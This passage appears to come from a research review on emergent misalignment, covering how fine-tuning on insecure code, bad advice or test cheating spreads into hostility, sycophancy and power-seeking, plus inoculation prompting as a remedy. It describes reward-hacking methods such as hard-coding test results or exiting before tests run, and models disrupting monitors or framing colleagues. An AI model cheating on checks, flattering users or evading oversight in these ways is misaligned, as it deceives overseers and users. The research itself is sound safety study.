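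The speed of re-alignment may depend partly on superficial properties of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, about 40 examples of sound financial advice re-aligned Qwen2.5-14B, but the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. According to the abstract, rapid re-alignment largely disappears after controlling for length. The results are less clear, because a caption still describes a trend of re-alignment after the correction. The clearer change was that the re-aligned model no longer resisted becoming misaligned again.

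### Ten features with different effects

Wang and colleagues kept nine other features, four of which involve sarcasm: sarcastic advice, satire, sarcasm in fiction, and mock instructions on what not to do. The other five respond to understatement, scathing reviews, conflict in fiction, miscellaneous fiction, and first-person narrative. Strengthening any of the ten could make GPT-4o misaligned.

The number of features is weak evidence against a single dimension, because a large sparse autoencoder can split one concept into several features, and the four sarcasm features point in similar directions. The features' different effects on behaviour are better evidence. When Wang and colleagues tested several kinds of misbehaviour separately, the toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal actions but not factual errors, while the satire feature increased factual errors. If both kinds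 of misbehaviour lay on a single dimension, anything that raised one should have raised the other.

Wang and colleagues call a model's scores on these separate tests its misalignment profile. Fine-tuning on insecure code produced the most distinctive profile, and the profiles for obviously wrong and subtly wrong advice also differed. None of the profiles matched the effect of strengthening any single feature, which suggests that fine-tuning changes several features at once.

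The combination of active features gives some clue to a model's behaviour. Models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd answers, and the feature for sarcasm in fiction was more active in them. Training on subtle errors tended to activate the understatement feature instead. The comparison between the sarcasm feature and absurd answers used only one training run per dataset, and Wang and colleagues say they have only a limited understanding of these links.

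### Whether different training sets move a model in the same direction

Researchers can also look for a misalignment direction without a sparse autoencoder by subtracting a model's average activity on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. Li and colleagues recount that Soligo and colleagues did this in 2025 for models trained on different kinds of bad advice. The directions were very similar, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8, which seemed to suggest a general misalignment direction.

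Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with a wider range of training data. One dataset contains unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. They also rewrote some of the data as code without changing its content.

| Model | Training sets compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Risky financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
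| Olmo-3.1-32B | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Bad medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Bad medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Bad medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

The directions agree when the datasets have a similar format and diverge when they don't, even if the content is the same. The direction for medical advice was closer to the one for a taste for bad recorder music than to the one for the same medical advice written as code. So the earlier agreement may have come partly from the question-and-answer format that the advice datasets share.

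Li and colleagues also tried removing directions from an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice. Removing the model's own misalignment direction reduced its rate of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction instead increased the rate to 15.28%. This increase is hard to reconcile with a general direction for misalignment. It is also odd on Li and colleagues' own account, because removing an unrelated direction should have made little difference. Removing several random directions would show whether such an increase is unusual.

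*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* suggests that the domains share several dimensions. Before any training on bad data, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read each answer twice, once with instructions describing the speaker as reckless and once as cautious. Since the answer was identical both times, any difference in the model's activity came from the description. The analysis kept the four main directions of difference in each of four domains. On a scale where 1 means identical, the sets from different domains overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with less than 0.001 for random sets.

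Coding, one of the four domains, fits this shared structure nearly as well as the other three. The model in this analysis hadn't trained on insecure code, so this finding doesn't necessarily contradict Li and colleagues' results. A model could represent reckless people similarly in every domain and still change in a different way when it trains on insecure code. The overlap across domains was also high (0.80) when the contrast was between writing styles, so high overlap isn't unique to bad characters.

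### What factor analysis adds

Factor analysis is a way to find shared dimensions in behaviour. Hunter and colleagues applied it to 19 of their 24 traits, leaving out compliance with harmful requests and four traits related to taste or ways of reasoning. They had 73 to 89 successfully altered versions of each of their three models, some trained and some only prompted, and treated each version like a person taking a personality test. The three clusters they found explained about half the variation. The names in the table are shorthand.

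| Cluster | Traits that rise together | Traits that fall as the others rise |
|---|---|---|
| Grandiosity | Narcissism, claiming superintelligence, risk-seeking, power-seeking, sycophancy, claiming sentience, acquiring resources | None |
| Care | Agreeableness, caring about the user, caring about animals, virtue ethics | Punitiveness, spitefulness, neuroticism |
| Principle | Honesty-humility, cooperation, rule-based ethics | None |

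The undesirable traits are split between two clusters, with narcissism in one and spitefulness in the other. No cluster dominates. Counting only each trait's largest loading, grandiosity accounts for about 20% of the variation, care for 15% and principle for 11%. Self-preservation hardly belongs to any cluster, as its largest loading is 0.07 in absolute value, although a general dimension of badness should have included it.

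The clusters are consistent across models. Each model's version of a cluster had a similarity of at least 0.92 to the average of the other two, while the similarity in randomly shuffled data rarely exceeded 0.58. But all three models had the same training examples, test questions and judge, so this consistency doesn't show that the clusters reflect dispositions inside the models.

The number of clusters is less certain. Hunter and colleagues compared their data with random tables of the same size and counted the factors that explained more than chance would. This comparison supported three factors for the two Qwen models and four for Nemotron. When they used only the versions trained by SFT to raise a trait, 14 to 18 per model, the same comparison supported only one or two. The factor analysis therefore can't rule out a single dimension for SFT, the method used in most experiments on emergent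 misalignment.

The analysis may also make the clusters look more separate than they are. Hunter and colleagues rotated the factors, a standard step that makes each one easier to interpret by giving it a few high loadings and many low ones. If a general factor affects all the traits, this kind of rotation tends to divide it among the clusters. It also keeps the factors uncorrelated, so it can't reveal a link between grandiosity and lack of care. Domingues and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 between the usual misalignment rate and the average shift in eight behaviours, which suggests that bad training data has some general effect.

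Factor analysis also cannot detect a shift that is the same in every run, because correlations measure only departures from the average. In the invented model with a shared shift, training on flattery raises boasting and training on boasting raises flattery, yet the correlation between the two traits across the four runs is −0.33, compared with 0.46 in the model with two clusters. Hunter and colleagues also subtracted each method's average effect before the analysis, which removed any differences in drift between methods.

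The choice of traits also affects which factors appear. For example, a set with many measures of self-importance will probably produce a factor for self-importance. The half of the variation that the clusters don't explain includes random error and the effect of deliberately training each run on its own target trait, so it isn't necessarily evidence of further dimensions.

### How much of the spillover is drift

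For three traits in Qwen3.5-9B, Hunter and colleagues' two estimates of drift point the same way but differ in size.

| Trait | Average effect of training on other traits | Effect of neutral data |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming sentience | +0.72 | +0.15 |
| Complying with harmful requests | +0.56 | +0.15 |
| Caring about the user | −0.99 | −0.34 |

Neutral data moved these traits only about a fifth to a third as far. So most of the average shift seems to come from training on examples that display some marked trait, whichever it is, rather than from fine-tuning itself. Neutral answers may also resemble what the model would have written anyway, which gives it less to learn.

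In Qwen3.5-9B, the average shift moved the model towards its base version. Traits tended to rise where the base model scored higher and fall where it scored lower, with a correlation of 0.88. Some of this would happen without any return to the base model, because almost any change lowers a trait that starts near the top of the scale, and the base model is likely to score lower on it too. After Hunter and colleagues adjusted for the starting scores, the correlation was still 0.72. Training on neutral data also shifted the model towards its base version, but less consistently (0.43).

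This drift resembles movement along a single dimension, but that dimension runs from the trained assistant to the base model rather than from good to bad. Training on good traits can also move a model along it, which may be why cooperation training made models less caring.

In an earlier experiment, Hunter and colleagues looked for a shared shift inside Qwen3-8B-Base. They trained 24 copies of the model, each on a different trait, and measured how training changed each copy's average activity on 50 neutral prompts. The changes in every pair of copies had a positive cosine, even when the traits were opposites. About half the size of each change was common to all the copies. After this common part was removed, the changes for opposite traits were no more opposed than those for random pairs. The common part can't be a return to the base model, because the copies started from a base model. It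 may come from learning to answer in the form of the training examples.

Hunter and colleagues' two drift forecasts correlate with the spillover from SFT at 0.58 and 0.34. Squaring these correlations suggests that drift accounts for between 12 and 34% of the variation in how the matrix's cells rank, which gives a rough idea of how much spillover would remain without drift. The rest of the variation is a mixture of random error and effects that depend on the target.

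At least some of the spillover depends on which trait is trained. The results of SFT on the same trait in the other models predicted a model's spillover better than its own drift did, even though they included no information about how that model tends to drift.

Researchers could use the published data to test for a single dimension more directly by subtracting the effect of neutral data from every row of the matrix, leaving out the target traits, and checking whether the remaining rows are multiples of one another. The SFT results make that unlikely. Training on spitefulness raised both power-seeking and punitiveness. On a single dimension, training on narcissism should have raised spitefulness if it raised either of those traits, but it did not raise spitefulness.

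## How spillover depends on model size, family and training stage

In the 24-trait experiment, largely the same traits shifted together in all three models, but other experiments found that some models are much more susceptible to spillover than others. Fine-tuning on insecure code made GPT-4o openly hostile and had little effect on Olmo-32B. Size may explain the difference, since GPT-4o is probably much larger, but the two models also come from different developers, had different earlier training, and may not have learned to write insecure code equally well.

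### Larger models and insecure code

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models of 4 to 671 billion parameters on 5,400 coding answers with security holes. As a control, they fine-tuned a copy of each model on secure code. They also repeated the open models' training from a second random starting point.

Their test has 240 unfinished sentences about topics such as deception, power and violence. One begins "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code wrote that it would threaten the person with a gun. A judge model scored three completions of each sentence from 0 to 10 for alignment. The table shows how much lower the insecure-code copy scored than the secure-code copy, so a positive gap means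 the insecure code did extra harm.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Gap, first run | Gap, second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-70B (base) | 70 | 0.99 | 2.06 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 | 0.33 | −0.37 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
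| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 30 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 | −1.46 | −0.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 8 | 0.07 | No data |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4 | −0.28 | 0.28 |

Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B had a statistically significant gap in both runs. GPT-4o's gap was 2.38. Across all 13 models, the correlation between model size and the gap was 0.67. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest there may be a threshold around 200 billion parameters, below which insecure code doesn't reliably cause broad misalignment.

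The evidence for a threshold is weak. Only four of the models are that large, two of them are versions of DeepSeek-V3.1, and GPT-4o's size is an outside estimate. Among the other nine, the correlation between size and the gaps in the table is only about 0.3, which could easily be chance. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that one or two large models, or differences between families, could explain the result.

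It also isn't obvious how to count parameters. Qwen3-235B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 22 billion of its parameters for each word. By that count it is smaller than Llama-3.1-70B, which uses all of its parameters for every word. Schreiber and Goldstein count the full 235 billion.

When Schreiber and Goldstein trained the 12 open models on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 became misaligned, including the one with 4 billion parameters. The correlation between size and misalignment rose to 0.90. Size therefore seems to affect how misaligned a model becomes more than whether it becomes misaligned, and the apparent size threshold may apply only to insecure code. Some of this effect is close to the training task, though, because one of the eight groups of test sentences concerns human safety and welfare.

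Other results count against a general size threshold. Wang and colleagues cite Turner and colleagues' finding that a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while staying 99% coherent. Schreiber and Goldstein report that Chua and colleagues found about 42% misalignment in Qwen3-32B and at most 9% in the 8-billion-parameter version after training on bad medical data, but none in Qwen3-32B after training on insecure code. Dickson and colleagues reportedly found that among models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, larger ones were less misaligned, although that trend could be due to chance.

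Fine-tuning on insecure code seems to consistently make large models less aligned. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* reports lower alignment in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B after this training. But the experiment included no small models, so it can't show that size is the reason.

### What else varies between large and small models

Comparing models within a family removes some of the differences other than size. In the table, the gap rises with size among the Qwen models trained as assistants and between the two Llama base models, but not between the two Llama models trained to follow instructions. Cheating was also followed by different kinds of misbehaviour in Olmo and GPT-OSS models, so model family can affect the form of spillover as well as its amount.

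Domingues and colleagues included several sizes of Qwen and Gemma in their benchmark to look for an effect of scale. The largest average rise in misbehaviour was in Ministral-3-14B, although they also tested Qwen models with 27 and 32 billion parameters. This suggests that a model's family can matter more than its size, at least in this range.

They left out mixture-of-experts models because they fine-tune with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. In a mixture-of-experts model, some of these parameters attach to components that are active only part of the time, so the same settings may change the model by a different amount. Schreiber and Goldstein used LoRA on both kinds of model, and the three largest open models they studied are all mixtures of experts.

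They also set each model's learning rate using a rule of thumb based on model size. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the model's parameters. Cutting it to 3% of the default for GPT-4o reduced the gap from 2.38 to 0.56, while the model kept 97.7% of what it had learned about writing insecure code. Some of the difference between large and small models could therefore come from their learning rates.

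A large model may also learn the target trait better. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, misalignment usually rose as the error on the training data fell, including in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on risky financial advice. A model that fits bad data more closely should then show more spillover, whatever its size. Schreiber and Goldstein did measure how quickly each model learned to write insecure code, using

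progress = (initial security − current security) / (initial security − final security).

This measure is 100% at the end of training by definition, even for a model whose code became only slightly less secure, so it can't show whether the small models learned the task as thoroughly as the large ones. Comparing models that write insecure code equally often would be fairer.

Training time complicates comparisons between models of different sizes. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the task by step 8 of 40, but the misalignment gap became significant only later. In the seven runs that ended in misalignment, the last saved version without a significant gap had learned 93% of the task on average. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that misalignment comes from training for too long and that stopping early usually avoids it. If large models learn faster, a fixed number of steps gives them more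 training after they have learned most of the task, which could make them look more susceptible than they are.

That conclusion applies better to code than to medical advice, where misalignment appeared after only 39% of the total fall in training error. A difference may also exist even if it isn't statistically significant. To look for hidden misalignment, Schreiber and Goldstein gave their two most consistently affected models system prompts that encouraged bad behaviour. When told to be evil, the early-stopped copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned completions 45% of the time, closer to the secure-code copy (36%) than to the fully trained one (74%). Under three such prompts, the early-stopped copy of Qwen3-235B gave misaligned completions 43 to 48% of the time, close to the fully trained copy (52 to 53%) and far above the secure-code copy (21 to 27%). Early stopping may have prevented misalignment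 in DeepSeek but only hidden it in Qwen, although both are large models.

### Models that never learned to refuse

Most of the models in these experiments had received safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. If this training suppresses bad behaviour, a model without it should be more susceptible to spillover. Wang and colleagues tested this with helpful-only versions of GPT-4o and o3-mini. To make the GPT-4o version, OpenAI removed safety-related questions and refusals from the training data, then rewarded the model for answering every query.

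The effect of refusal training on misalignment depended on the fine-tuning method. It made little difference when GPT-4o was trained on wrong answers through SFT. But when RL rewarded wrong answers, the helpful-only version of o3-mini, which had no refusal training, became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary version.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the starting model matters more in RL because RL trains a model on its own answers. The difference is visible in simplified formulas for how training changes a model:

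SFT: change ∝ Σ q(y) ∇ ln π(y)

RL: change ∝ Σ π(y) (r(y) − r̄) ∇ ln π(y)

Both sums run over possible answers y. The term ∇ ln π(y) is the change in parameters that would make the answer y more likely. In SFT, its weight is q(y), the answer's share of the training data. In RL, its weight is π(y), the model's probability of giving the answer, multiplied by how far the answer's reward r(y) exceeds the average reward r̄. An answer that the model almost never gives has almost no effect on RL, however high its reward.

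Suppose reinforcement learning samples eight answers to each prompt. If a model gives a malicious answer one time in a thousand, only 0.8% of prompts will get at least one, so training can rarely reward one. That share rises to 44% if the model gives malicious answers 7% of the time. SFT supplies the bad answers directly, so it matters less how often the starting model would have produced them.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't isolate it. The SFT comparison used GPT-4o and the RL comparison used o3-mini, so the model changed along with the method. The limits on incoherence in the RL runs could also matter, because helpful-only models that stayed coherent longer would have trained more before the test. Running SFT and RL on the same pair of models, with the same amount of learning, would be a better test.

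The helpful-only models also differ from ordinary models with their safety training removed. The helpful-only o3-mini still refused in some subject areas. Helpful-only GPT-4o scored 7% on the misalignment test before any further fine-tuning. About half of its misaligned answers recommended suicide to users who had asked for help with an ordinary problem, and most of the rest were unrequested insults or reckless instructions. Rewarding the model for answering everything had apparently taught it to produce harmful content unprompted, which is a kind of spillover.

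Ordinary GPT-4o still scored 0% for misalignment after learning to cheat. In the helpful-only version, the same training raised the rate to as much as three times its original level, but the bad answers were still mostly of the same kinds as before. Training on wrong advice or insecure code, by contrast, produced the same broad misalignment in both versions.

Cheating may not have been the specific cause, because fine-tuning on harmless human-written answers also amplified the existing faults. That looks more like drift than the effect of a bad character. Wang and colleagues don't know whether other slightly misaligned models would react the same way. Even so, the result is a reason not to rely too much on null results from well-behaved models, because the same training data could worsen a fault that another model already has.

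Base models haven't had safety training or any other training as an assistant. In Schreiber and Goldstein's results, the average gap for DeepSeek-V3.1 was 3.74, about twice that of its base version. The base version had the larger gap for Qwen3-30B (0.67 against 0.27) and for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Assistant training therefore had no consistent effect on spillover from insecure code. The test may also measure something different in a base model, which could complete "I would" as a character in a thriller.

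Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models with higher alignment scores at the start lost more alignment when trained on insecure code (a correlation of −0.60). But the starting score was only weakly correlated with the gap between the insecure-code and secure-code copies (−0.15). Models that start out better aligned seem to lose more alignment from fine-tuning of any kind, but they aren't clearly more sensitive to the insecure code itself.

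### Personas form early in pretraining

According to the persona explanation, fine-tuning on bad data amplifies a character that the model already knows. If so, that character must form before safety training, which comes late in a model's development. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for when this happens. They tested 17 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B from different points in pretraining for evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous dispositions.

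Moskvoretskii and colleagues adapted a method that, by their account, Chen and colleagues developed in 2025 for models that follow instructions. Base models don't reliably do so, so the researchers described a character called Alex and asked how he would behave in situations such as finding a neighbour's wallet. They had the model continue descriptions of an evil Alex and a harmless one, and took the difference in its average internal activity between the two as a direction for evil. They then tested the direction by using it to steer the model on neutral questions.

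Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may have formed earlier, because the method works only once a model can write coherent text. The direction for evil reached full strength early, while the one for humor had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

Directions from early in pretraining also brought out the same dispositions when added to the finished assistant, even though pretraining later refined them considerably. The earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions. Later training, mostly the DPO stage, made the evil and sycophantic directions less effective but did not remove them. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found a broadly similar pattern in Apertus-8B, another open model, except that evil directions from most of its pretraining had almost no effect on the finished assistant.

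These results support one assumption of the persona explanation, that a representation of evil behaviour exists long before anyone fine-tunes the model on bad data and that assistant training doesn't erase it. They don't show that fine-tuning on insecure code or wrong advice uses that representation, because Moskvoretskii and colleagues didn't train any trait. They also can't show whether a model has one bad character or several separate dispositions, since either could form during pretraining.

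The evil and impolite directions changed in parallel during pretraining, while the sycophantic one changed little, which hints that evil and impoliteness are more closely related to each other than to sycophancy. Hunter and colleagues similarly found spite and sycophancy in different clusters of behaviour. To connect the two findings, researchers would need to train a model to be rude and check whether cruelty rises more than sycophancy does.

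### When models become sycophantic

Researchers often blame sycophancy on preference training, which includes DPO. People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so the answer they choose may often be the more flattering one. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this explanation on three small open models with released versions from each stage of training. Two of their tests measure how often a model gives up a correct answer under pressure and how often it sides with the user's opinion on philosophy, politics or language research. The third measures flattering or evasive responses to people who want personal advice.

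| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Giving up a correct answer | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Giving up a correct answer | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Agreeing with opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Agreeing with opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
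| Agreeing with opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Personal advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Personal advice | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Personal advice | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In all nine rows, the score after SFT was at least 92% of the score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four rows, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, so most of the sycophancy was already present after SFT. The 92% figure slightly overstates how much, because it comes from Tülu 3's agreement with opinions, where a model that ignored the user's views would still agree about half the time. Measured from 50%, Tülu 3's score after SFT was 83% of its score after preference training.

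The three kinds of sycophancy also developed differently. Compared with their base versions, all three models were worse at giving personal advice after SFT but better at keeping correct answers. This is further evidence that sycophancy is more than one trait.

DPO had a much larger effect on OLMo 3 in Blank and colleagues' experiment than in Yang and colleagues' test. Before DPO, the model gave in only 12% of the time in Blank's experiment, which left far more room for an increase than the 60.5% in Yang's test. Preference training can therefore have a large effect on one measure of sycophancy and little on another.

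Yang and colleagues also compared the training data by calculating a direction for sycophancy inside each model and measuring how strongly the training examples activated it. In two of the three models, SFT examples activated it about as strongly as preference examples did, and there were 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples. This suggests that SFT exposes models to more sycophancy, but the number of examples may be a poor guide because DPO responds to the contrast between answers. Much of the SFT data also came from other models that had undergone preference training, so preferences could have influenced it indirectly.

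OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose by 11.7 points in the final training stage, the largest increase during its later training. This stage uses RL on tasks with answers that a program can check. The rise may be spillover, since these rewards have no obvious connection to users' opinions. But Yang and colleagues didn't train a control version without the rewards, so longer training or something else in the data could also explain it.

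### Similar averages can hide different weaknesses

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 models through 741 saved versions, most of them from pretraining. They gave each version a short moral dilemma along with an answer that they had written for it, such as that an action was wrong. A simulated user then disagreed. As a control, the user made a neutral remark instead, because models often change their answers without any pressure. The measure is

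capitulation = P(switch after an opposing opinion) − P(switch after a neutral remark).

Most of the models already gave in to users before SFT or preference training. In OLMo-3 7B, capitulation rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps when developers added instruction-style data late in pretraining. In Apertus 8B, it stayed low until SFT raised it from 0.10 to 0.27. Across 29 models, the median absolute change in capitulation from the base version to the final one was 0.11, with increases in some models and decreases in others.

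Huang and Cai also recorded which questions made each model switch its answer, and training after the base model had a much larger effect on this. Hermes-3 and Meta's assistant are both built on the Llama-3.1 8B base model. On a dilemma about someone who puts peanuts in cookies for an allergic friend, an opposing opinion raised the probability of switching from 0.12 to 0.94 for Hermes-3, but only from 0.49 to 0.60 for Meta's assistant.

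To measure this pattern, researchers used earlier or related versions of each final model to predict which questions it would give in on under pressure, after accounting for questions on which those versions switched answers without pressure. For Tülu-3 8B, predicting from its own preference-stage version removed 85% of the remaining error, while predicting from another model with the same base removed only 19%. Two models can therefore be equally sycophantic on average but give in on different questions.

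The same could be true of spillover. Training on cheating might raise average sycophancy equally in two models, but on medical questions in one and political questions in the other. A short test could then detect the rise in one model and miss it in the other. Huang and Cai didn't test this possibility, and the items in their main set concern only moral judgements with two possible answers.

None of the three studies of when traits form trains a model on one trait and measures another. They show when a disposition becomes visible, but the data, the training objective and the amount of training all change from stage to stage, so two traits that appear at the same stage may have different causes. A trait present before SFT could still increase during later training on something else. Researchers could test for spillover at each stage directly by giving the released base, SFT and DPO versions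 of OLMo the same training on cheating, with a no-hack baseline for each. They could then compare how much deception and sycophancy increase.

The table below sorts the main comparisons by how many factors change at once. "Post-training" covers everything after pretraining, so even comparisons that vary only post-training can't show which part of it matters.

| Comparison | What varies | Result |
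|---|---|---|
| **One main factor** | | |
| GPT-4o trained on insecure code at two learning rates | Learning rate | Gap of 2.38 at the default rate and 0.56 at 3% of it |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and its base version | Post-training | Larger gap in the assistant (3.74 against 1.82) |
| Qwen3-30B assistant and base versions | Post-training | Larger gap in the base version (0.67 against 0.27) |
| Ordinary and helpful-only GPT-4o after SFT on wrong answers | Post-training | Similar misalignment |
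| **Several factors** | | |
| Llama-3.1 base models with 8 and 70 billion parameters | Size and possibly learning rate | Larger gap in the larger model (1.53 against 0.07) |
| Thirteen models trained on insecure code | Size, family, architecture, post-training and learning rate | Correlation of 0.67 between size and gap |
| Ordinary and helpful-only o3-mini after RL | Post-training and possibly the amount of RL | More misalignment in the helpful-only version |
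| SFT on GPT-4o and RL on o3-mini | Training method and model | Refusal training made a difference only in the RL experiment |
| SFT and preference-trained versions of three small models | Data, training objective and amount of training | Sycophancy rose in four of nine cases |
| Tülu-3 8B and another model with the same base | Data, training objective and amount of post-training | They gave in to pressure on different questions |

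## Whether spillover persists when the trained behaviour is presented as acceptable

Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the same insecure code made a model broadly misaligned when users in the training data hadn't asked for security holes, but not when they had. Other researchers have since generalised this comparison by training models on the same behaviour with prompts that give it different meanings. If the associative or persona account is right, permitting cheating in the training prompt should stop it from spreading to sabotage. Permission should help only partly if cheating belongs to a fixed cluster of traits, and not at all if spillover comes from non-specific damage from fine-tuning.

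The test works only if the model also learns to behave this way without permission. If it cheats only with permission, training hasn't increased the target trait in ordinary use.

### How inoculation prompting works

Two teams published the method in October 2025, after discovering that they were testing the same idea. It has four steps.

1. Take a training set whose answers show an unwanted trait.
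2. Add an instruction to the prompts that asks for the trait or describes it, and leave the answers as they are.
3. Fine-tune the model on the modified set.
4. Remove the instruction and test the model on ordinary prompts.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model also answered unrelated questions in Spanish and in capitals. When the training prompts said "You always speak in Spanish", it later answered in English, often still in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, it later stopped using capitals but often still answered in Spanish.

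They suggest that the instruction works by making the trait less surprising. Fine-tuning reduces a model's error on each answer, which is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to that answer. Suppose a model would answer in Spanish 1% of the time without the instruction and 95% with it. The choice of language then contributes about 4.6 to the error without the instruction and 0.05 with it. Because so little error is left to remove, training with the instruction barely pushes the model towards speaking Spanish everywhere. The capitals are still surprising, so the model learns those.

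Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on cheating and sycophancy in a second paper with the main title *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained the base model Qwen-2-7B on code that hard-codes the expected test result. When the training prompts asked for code that works only on the given test, the model cheated less and solved more problems than a copy trained without that request. Unrelated instructions, such as avoiding C#, worked much less well.

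Wichers and colleagues also found that the instructions that most strongly brought out a behaviour before training were usually the best at inoculating against it. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases. The exception was Qwen-2-7B, where none of the instructions produced any cheating before training, but they still reduced it afterwards. This doesn't necessarily contradict the explanation based on surprise, because an instruction can make an answer more probable without making it common enough to appear in a test.

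Small changes in an instruction's wording can matter a great deal. When Gemma 2B was trained to praise users and confirm their solutions, the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced its later agreement with wrong solutions. Replacing "Behave" with "Respond" removed much of the benefit. Most instructions to praise the user reduced later praise but not agreement, which is further evidence that flattery and agreement are partly separate.

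These experiments mainly show that inoculation can suppress the target trait. To learn about spillover, we need cases in which the target trait survives.

### Less hostility from the same insecure code

Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, reward hacking, and unpopular aesthetic preferences. They added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to all three. Broad misalignment fell sharply each time, but the models kept the narrow behaviour even without the instruction. For example, the model trained on insecure code still wrote it, but gave far fewer hostile answers to unrelated questions.

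This is strong evidence against non-specific change as the main cause of the hostility, since the training answers were the same with and without the instruction. A comparison of two instructions strengthens this evidence. Telling the model that its code often contains subtle errors but that it is otherwise helpful and harmless prevented most of the misalignment, while a placebo with similar wording but no mention of errors did not.

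However, an instruction that calls the assistant evil explains the insecure code without presenting it as acceptable, and the explanation applies only while the instruction is present. Inoculation therefore seems to depend more on explaining the behaviour than on excusing it. This is consistent with the persona account, since playing a villain on request reveals little about the assistant's usual character.

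The aesthetic preferences are harder to explain. A fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos isn't malicious, yet the evil-assistant instruction reduced the misalignment from training on such answers. Tan and colleagues think the model treats the data as malicious anyway. The instruction may instead limit the spread of any change of character, malicious or not. A placebo instruction would help to separate these possibilities, but Tan and colleagues compared instructions only for insecure code and for models with a hidden trigger.

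They also created an association themselves and then used it to inoculate. They taught Qwen2.5-7B that it writes in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob", then trained it on answers in capitalized Spanish. Adding "You are Bob" to the prompts was about as effective as a direct instruction at keeping the model from learning to answer in Spanish. "You are Alice" had a much weaker effect on capitals. So a link that researchers add can control what a model learns later, though not reliably.

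### Cheating with permission

Both 2025 papers used supervised fine-tuning. Jose and Stastny tested inoculation during reinforcement learning, where a model learns to cheat because cheating is rewarded. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with GRPO on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so that an honest solution would fail. The system prompt described two ways to cheat, by ending the program before the tests run or by hard-coding the expected results. Most runs lasted 24 steps. In the control, they closed the loopholes.

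They tried two inoculation prompts. One said that the model's only goal was to get past the grading script and that the task description was just a guide. The other said that the training was meant to find weaknesses in the environment, so cheating was helpful and aligned. Each condition had five runs.

Their misalignment score is the average of ten parts. Two are the scenarios in which a model can disrupt a monitor or frame a colleague. The other eight come from conversations run with Petri, covering 101 situations. These eight include deceiving the user unprompted and cooperating with misuse. Four of them are closely related ratings of how concerning, disappointing or worthy of attention the model's behaviour was, so the average counts some bad behaviour several times.

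Cheating raised misalignment, starting at about the point in training when the models learned to cheat. Models trained with an inoculation prompt also learned to cheat, but their misalignment stayed close to that of models that never learned to cheat. This result fits the associative and persona accounts, and is hard to explain if cheating and the other behaviours belong to one fixed cluster.

Two things weaken the result. First, the effect that inoculation had to prevent was fairly small, since the average score without the monitor scenario was 0.265 for the original model and 0.298 after it learned to cheat. Second, Jose and Stastny measured cheating during training, when the prompt permitted it, so the inoculated models may have learned to cheat in general or only when given permission. Testing them on the same coding problems without permission would show which.

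### Documents that praise cheating

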